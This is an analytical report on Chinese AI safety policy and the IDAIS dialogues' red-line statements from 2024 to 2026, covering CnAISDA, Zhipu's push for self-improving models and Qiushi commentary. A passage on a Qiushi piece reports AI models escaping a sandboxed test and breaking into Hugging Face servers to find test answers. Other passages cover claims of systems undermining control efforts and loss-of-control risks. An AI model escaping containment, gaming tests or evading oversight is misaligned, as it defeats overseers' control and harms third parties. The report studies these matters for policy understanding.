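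Sheehan's reading depends on where the drafters put the clause. It is in a subsection on public security, along with disaster relief, food and drug safety, and protection against biological hazards. The drafters covered AI-generated content in a separate section. He concludes that they had large-scale threats to public safety in mind, and the ambiguity of *anquan* matters much less here than usual. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) also judged that AI safety had moved rapidly up the party's agenda.

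Official explanations over the next few weeks were less consistent:

- An explainer issued with the decision mentioned risks to employment, privacy and "the norms of international relations". It did not explicitly mention loss of control or the other extreme risks that worried the signatories.
- A senior official from Jiangsu Province, writing in the *People's Daily*, called for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose large models controllable. This was much closer to the signatories' concerns.
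- A study guide for party officials told them to "abandon uninhibited growth" that sacrifices safety, in The Economist's translation. Its compilers wrote that AI would determine "the fate of all mankind" and must always remain controllable.
- Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the Cyberspace Administration, told the state news agency on 12 August that China would strengthen its own large models and computing power, guide the use of AI, and maintain *anquan* bottom lines by writing standards. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* summarises the interview.

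The study guide contains the strongest language, and foreign analysts emphasized Xi's part in it. An article published by the Carnegie Endowment (2024) names him and three senior advisers as the guide's editors, and cites the guide as part of the growing evidence that party leaders were aware of potentially catastrophic risks. Interpret: China, a translation project at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, attributes the compilation to teams at two publishing houses under the party's propaganda and personnel departments, so Xi's editorship may have been largely formal. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, in *AI Policy in China*, called the plenum one of the strongest public signs of concern among top leaders, though she too was waiting to see how the government would carry out the instruction.

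The Economist comes closest to connecting all this with the Beijing statement. It presents the March meeting as a sign of the worried scientists' growing influence and reports that "a short time later" party leaders held study sessions on AI risks, but it does not identify the sessions or say who taught them. The leaders had also heard the warning from other sources. Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, had spoken to Xi about catastrophic AI risk in July 2023, and the national standards committee had listed self-replication and deception as long-term risks before the scientists met in Beijing. The evidence shows only that the plenum followed the statement by four months.

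The worried scientists had not won the argument inside the government either. The Economist reports that the industry ministry raised safety concerns, but that the science ministry and the economic planners wanted faster development, and most security officials thought falling behind America was the greater danger. A national AI law planned for 2024 dropped off the government's agenda because of these disagreements.

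### The claim made in Venice

The third IDAIS meeting took place in Venice in early September 2024, two months after the plenum. FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, quotes Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the signatories, as saying that governments, "including China", had used IDAIS statements as "a critical and credible source of references" for their policies and regulations.

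Zhang was in a position to know, since he had helped to convene the dialogues and knew many officials. But he also had an interest in their success, and he named no policy, regulation or government department. His claim was about the dialogues as a whole, so it may not refer to the red lines at all. The remark is missing from his own institute's Chinese report, Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2024), which was reprinted from the organisers' social media account, and from its English counterpart, Tsinghua AIR's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024). An editor may simply have cut it, though Chinese readers would have been the most interested in a claim to have shaped Chinese regulation.

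At an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Concordia AI cited the Beijing statement's five red lines as something governments could draw on. The Venice signatories wrote that developers must show their national authorities that their systems will not cross red lines "such as those defined in the IDAIS-Beijing consensus statement". Neither Concordia AI nor the Venice signatories were acting for the Chinese state.

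Ideas also seem to have travelled from China into the dialogues. In July 2024 several Chinese institutions published a paper on AI safety as a "global public good", with Xue as lead drafter. When the Venice signatories met two months later, with Xue taking part remotely, they put the same phrase in the title of their statement.

### A Chinese counterpart to the safety institutes

The most tangible development after the Beijing statement was the creation of AI safety organisations in China. Britain and the United States had announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and some Chinese experts wanted China to have one too. Several Chinese panellists spoke in favour of the idea at BAAI's annual conference in June 2024. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up rival candidates for a national institute, some with websites that purported to represent a Chinese institute. Zeng Yi announced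 a "Chinese AI Safety Network" that June and led a new institute for the city of Beijing.

The contest ended in February 2025 with the launch of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* notes that the association's founders presented it as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes. Xue's institute at Tsinghua co-hosted the launch, and the association uses a Tsinghua address and phone number. Singer and colleagues name Yao, Xue, Zeng and Fu Ying as notable figures in building it. Fu does not appear on its website, but she announced it in Paris and in an article for the South China Morning Post, where she wrote that it had government support.

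The wording of the launch document is the best evidence that it drew on the dialogues. In the Chinese version, which Singer and colleagues reproduce, the drafters call for further "scientific consensus" on "risks and red lines", matching the official Chinese translation of the Venice statement almost character for character. Like the Beijing signatories, they write of "catastrophic or existential risks". They also want the means to curb the distribution and operation of dangerous models, which the Beijing signatories had wanted governments to have.

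The six proposals that Singer and colleagues reproduce, however, omit much of the Beijing statement's substance, including the five red lines themselves, the one-third share of research budgets and the plan to tie market access to international audits. Because the same small circle was behind both texts, the resemblance shows that the signatories brought their own language to a new body, not that the government adopted it.

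Singer and colleagues based their study on dozens of interviews and a survey of hundreds of Chinese documents and media reports. They conclude that CnAISDA's main function is to represent China abroad. Its members include BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which all already tested models in some way, but the association itself tested none. It appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, whereas Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. The association's website was only in English. Its name also varied with the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

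They also judge that the government's support "likely stems primarily from aspirations for global participation". This is an inference, because they could not establish which part of the government had backed the association. They still think the association's leading figures are genuinely worried about catastrophe. On their account, the experts got a platform for their concerns and the state got representation at international meetings, without either having to share the other's reasons. Fu's article shows how closely the experts' concerns and the state's interests could fit together. She urged the leading AI powers to cooperate on catastrophic risks, then defended open-source models, in which Chinese companies were strong, against Bengio's warnings.

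The official summary of the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Concordia AI considered this one of the most specific discussions of safety mechanisms in a high-level document up to then. Singer and colleagues think the people behind CnAISDA may have influenced Xi's thinking, but their only evidence is the timing and the similarity of the concerns. In June 2025 they still described the group as a minority in a Chinese policy world concerned mainly with development and competitiveness.

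## What the signatories and the Chinese government did, July 2025 to December 2026

Signatories of the Beijing statement met again in Shanghai in July 2025 and in London in April 2026. Some of the original Chinese signatories dropped out and new ones joined, and the focus of the statements shifted from future dangers to present ones.

### Who signed again

Of the 13 China-based signatories, IDAIS lists seven under the Venice statement of September 2024 and five under the Shanghai statement. At least two, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, signed the London declaration, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

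Ya-Qin Zhang probably signed at Venice, which would bring the total there to eight, but sources disagree. IDAIS leaves him off its list for that meeting, while the organisers' separate profiles mark him as a signatory and Futurism described him as one. The profiles are not fully reliable, since they also seem to add McGurk to the Oxford and Beijing lists. But Zhang was one of the four conveners at Venice, and the organisers' announcement quoted him praising the dialogues, so an omission from the list is more likely than a refusal to sign.

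| Beijing signatory | Venice, September 2024 | Shanghai, July 2025 | London, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Fu Ying, Xue Lan | Yes | Yes | Unconfirmed |
| Tian Tian | No | Yes | Unconfirmed |
| Zeng Yi, Yang Yaodong, HongJiang Zhang, Wang Zhongyuan | Yes | No | Unconfirmed |
| Huang Tiejun, Zhang Peng, Li Hang, Edward Tian | No | No | Unconfirmed |

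Nine of the 13 therefore signed at least one more statement. Three of the four who signed in neither Venice nor Shanghai came from business, including the two who worked for developers of large models. The fourth was Huang, who had been writing about the dangers of AGI for longer than almost anyone else in the group, so not signing is poor evidence that someone changed his mind. Zeng also did not sign in Shanghai, but later in 2025 he helped to launch an international research network on AI development and governance. Beijing Normal University reports that he chaired the ceremony with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who had signed in Shanghai.

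The new signatories matter more than the people who dropped out. Of the 32 people on the Shanghai list, 15 worked in China, and ten of those had not signed in Beijing. Two of the ten came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, including Wei Kai, who directs its AI institute. Another two were researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-hosted the meeting. Both organizations test AI models, and neither had a signatory in Beijing. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, attended but is not on the list. Among the foreign signatories, Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed at Venice and again in Shanghai, so Chinese developers were no longer the only AI developers with staff among the signatories.

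### What the later statements asked for

In Beijing the signatories had treated deception as something to prevent. In Shanghai they wrote that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and they gave examples. They did not say that any model had crossed the narrower Beijing red line on deception. The Shanghai claim was still harder for a sceptic to sign, because it was about systems already in use, while the Beijing statement warned that AI "may" bring catastrophe one day.

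The Shanghai signatories wanted developers to test their models rigorously and monitor them before and after release. They also called for red lines that other countries could verify, an international body to coordinate the verification, and research into systems that are safe by design. As in Beijing, they then presented the text to senior Chinese officials and company executives. IDAIS again named none of them, and this time it did not mention that the officials were enthusiastic.

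The London statement, written when the scientists met at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026, dealt instead with people who use AI to attack others. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the full text in both languages. The signatories predicted that within a year terrorists, criminals and even lone individuals with few resources would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states. "Some damage is now likely," they wrote, because preparation had lagged. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. They were concerned about it because AI systems had gone in two years from scoring well below PhD-level experts to outperforming them at tasks such as writing laboratory protocols.

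This filled a gap in the Beijing statement, whose line on cyberattacks covered only those an AI system carries out autonomously. But in London the signatories said much less about loss of control. Three of the five Beijing lines had dealt with machines that copy themselves, gain power or deceive their makers. The signatories now mentioned loss of control only once, in the second-to-last sentence, as one of the "broader set of risks ahead", and did not use the word "existential".

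Their proposals had also become easier for Beijing to accept in one respect. The proposals no longer included the plan to make market access depend on international audits or the demand for a third of research budgets. The London signatories wanted each leading country to build its own capacity to test models, and they asked the United States and China in particular to recognise a common threat. Both governments already acknowledge the threat of terrorists with cyberweapons.

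The text was more demanding in another respect. The signatories wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger tests and delay a model's release, and to put those levels into a legal agreement instead of relying on promises. They thought delays were especially important for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because a developer cannot recall one after release. Fu had defended open-source models in 2025 as a Chinese strength. By signing in London, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang backed a limit that would heavily affect Chinese companies. This is better evidence of their conviction than another endorsement of human control would be.

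The English says that "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, but the official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. This looks like carelessness with Chinese numerals, not policy, and it is a reason not to draw strong conclusions from single words in the earlier translations either.

### Zhipu and the self-improvement line

Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, did not sign again, but his company stayed involved. In May 2024 Zhipu joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, the only Chinese company among the original 16. The companies promised to define levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. Zhipu itself made these voluntary commitments, whereas Zhang, rather than the company, had signed the Beijing statement.

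Tang Jie, Zhipu's co-founder and chief scientist, signed the Venice statement, which referred to the Beijing red lines. The Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* also lists him among the call's first supporters, as the founder of Z.ai, the name Zhipu now uses abroad.

By November 2026 Tang was promoting recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that produces them. The first Beijing red line restricts this. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that he called it a critical path to AGI. He also said that it would create new risks for human oversight. *Trump on superintelligence*, by the blogger jacquesthibs (2026), reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

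Whether such a model would cross the line depends on what Zhipu means. In machine learning, "self-training" often describes a model that learns from its own answers, while engineers choose the task, supply the computers and decide whether to keep the result. That kind of model improves with human approval and assistance, which the Beijing signatories allowed. "Fully" suggests a system that runs the whole process itself. Such a system would cross the line even if a manager at Zhipu approved every round, and Zhipu could not comply by building it and then promising to supervise it.

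Zhipu has not necessarily crossed the red line that its chief executive endorsed in 2024, because it has stated an aim and not yet built the finished product. But its work is moving it closer to that line. Tang's warning about oversight suggests that he knows this, though it is easier to give a warning than to decide to stop.

jacquesthibs offers a possible explanation, which he presents as an impression. He thinks that people at Chinese AI companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Tencent's chief AI scientist, for instance, called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Someone who expects machines to become about as capable as people could support red lines and still regard self-improvement as ordinary engineering. The Beijing signatories were worried about what might come after that point.

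The demand that developers spend a third of their research budgets on safety would test the companies better than any signature. None of Tang's statements give a figure for Zhipu's safety spending. Outsiders have even less evidence about ByteDance, since nobody from the company signed at Venice or in Shanghai.

### Xi's speech and an escaped model, July 2026

President Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. One of his four points was to strengthen awareness of risk and keep AI *anquan kekong* (安全可控), which, as before, could mean either "safe and controllable" or "secure and controllable".

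A week later, a commentary on the website of *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, was much less ambiguous. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), Zhong Yan (2026) wrote that something people had long feared had finally happened. OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, had escaped from an isolated cybersecurity test. They reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently because they had worked out that material for the test might be there. Zhong compared them to a student who climbs out of the examination hall to search the teacher's drawers for the answers.

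Zhong then described Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that turns the whole planet into paperclips because nobody gave it any other goal. He argued from it that a capable system can cause disaster without malice, and that approving each of its statements does not ensure that thousands of small actions will have a safe outcome. He cited Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of complete loss of control. He also cited Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who objected that people who expect a takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. Zhong concluded that a growing number of people regarded loss of control as a real risk.

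Zhong was describing, in plain language and in a party outlet, the same danger that the Beijing signatories had described. But he blamed the escape on America's market-led approach and said that refusing to develop AI was not an option. He proposed guardrails on the most advanced models, clear limits on what an AI agent may decide, and records of what it does.

### "Fear-mongering", September 2026

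The Chinese government's tone changed when the heads of American companies called for slower development of the most advanced AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for this on 12 September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk made similar appeals that weekend. Two days after the essay, a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, responded that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

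Guo's wording was less pointed in Xinhua's Chinese report, where he says that spreading "all kinds of threat narratives" (散播各种威胁叙事) serves nobody's interest. The phrase could mean stories about dangerous AI, as in Xinhua's headline, or stories about a dangerous China, which Amodei had also told.

State newspapers concentrated on China. Qi's Global Times article, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026), quoted Chinese experts who thought that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. ChinaTechNews concluded in *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) that both presidents had rejected a slowdown. It cited Trump's own statement that the only guardrail America needed was a strong and smart president, but its only evidence for Xi's position was Guo's remark.

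In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) think that foreign observers misread this reaction. Amodei had asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on Chinese "distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's. He wanted these measures to preserve the American lead, which he believed would make a slowdown possible. Sheehan and Zhuang argue that when a technology proposal comes with an attack on the Communist Party, the party will always answer the attack.

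The timing supports them. In June and July, Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had all said that safety might require slowing down. Chinese media reported these statements, and the government did not respond. If the government had objected to the idea itself, it would probably have said so that summer, although what its spokespeople say also depends on what reporters ask.

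Sheehan and Zhuang found more scepticism than rejection outside the government. Many Chinese commentators doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted a slowdown was feasible. Some influential people in Chinese AI policy told them privately that they were increasingly worried and interested in slowing development as one possible response. Sheehan and Zhuang do not name these people, so it is unclear whether they include any of the 13. Guo was not contradicting the Beijing statement, whose signatories had asked for limits on particular abilities, not a general slowdown.

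### The *Qiushi* essay, November 2026

On 16 November the print edition of *Qiushi* carried the strongest warning yet. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan added that during an "intelligence explosion" (*zhineng baofa*, 智能爆发), AI may develop goals that do not match human expectations, and major risks that "threaten human survival" may even appear. According to jacquesthibs, some Chinese readers understand *zhineng baofa* more loosely, as a burst of progress. The sentence about survival is hard to read in a similarly mild way.

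According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. A comparison with 2024 supports his view. That year's party study guide said that AI would determine the fate of all mankind, which can be read as a statement about its importance. Qing described how a catastrophe might happen, in much the same terms as Huang, Gao and their co-authors had used in 2021. On 27 November *Qiushi*'s website republished the section on dangers with the warning intact, so the editors evidently still stood by it.

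There is also a good case that the essay did not change policy. As jacquesthibs points out, some readers may take it as the journal's own view. Qing did not call for slower development, and the warning takes up one sentence in a long paragraph that also covers deepfakes, autonomous weapons and AI-assisted attacks on city water and power systems. Qing gave as much space to the gap between rich and poor countries.

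The essay's recommendations only partly match what the Beijing signatories wanted. Qing called for "uncrossable" safety red lines and AI that always remains under human control, but did not say what the red lines should forbid. He defended each country's right to choose its own form of regulation and opposed a single template, whereas the signatories had wanted a common global standard enforced through access to markets. Qing also proposed that countries build trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, though this would be slow for anyone who believes that models are already slipping out of control.

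Three days after the essay appeared, Xi and Trump met at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day, Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI, and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. The source for both remarks is jacquesthibs, who found little further detail in China's short record of the meeting. Keeping humans involved in those decisions is a form of human control, but it would not stop a laboratory from building a system that improves itself.

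Zhong and Qing did not mention the dialogues, the Beijing statement or any of its Chinese signatories. Hinton is the only signatory in either text, and Zhong took his estimate from a 2025 speech in Shanghai. Both writers credited Xi's July speech as their guide and repeated the Politburo's April 2025 formula of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. The similar language may be partly due to the scientists who had been advising officials for years, or to the escaped models that Zhong described. The most direct claim of influence is still the one Ya-Qin Zhang made at Venice, two years before either text appeared.
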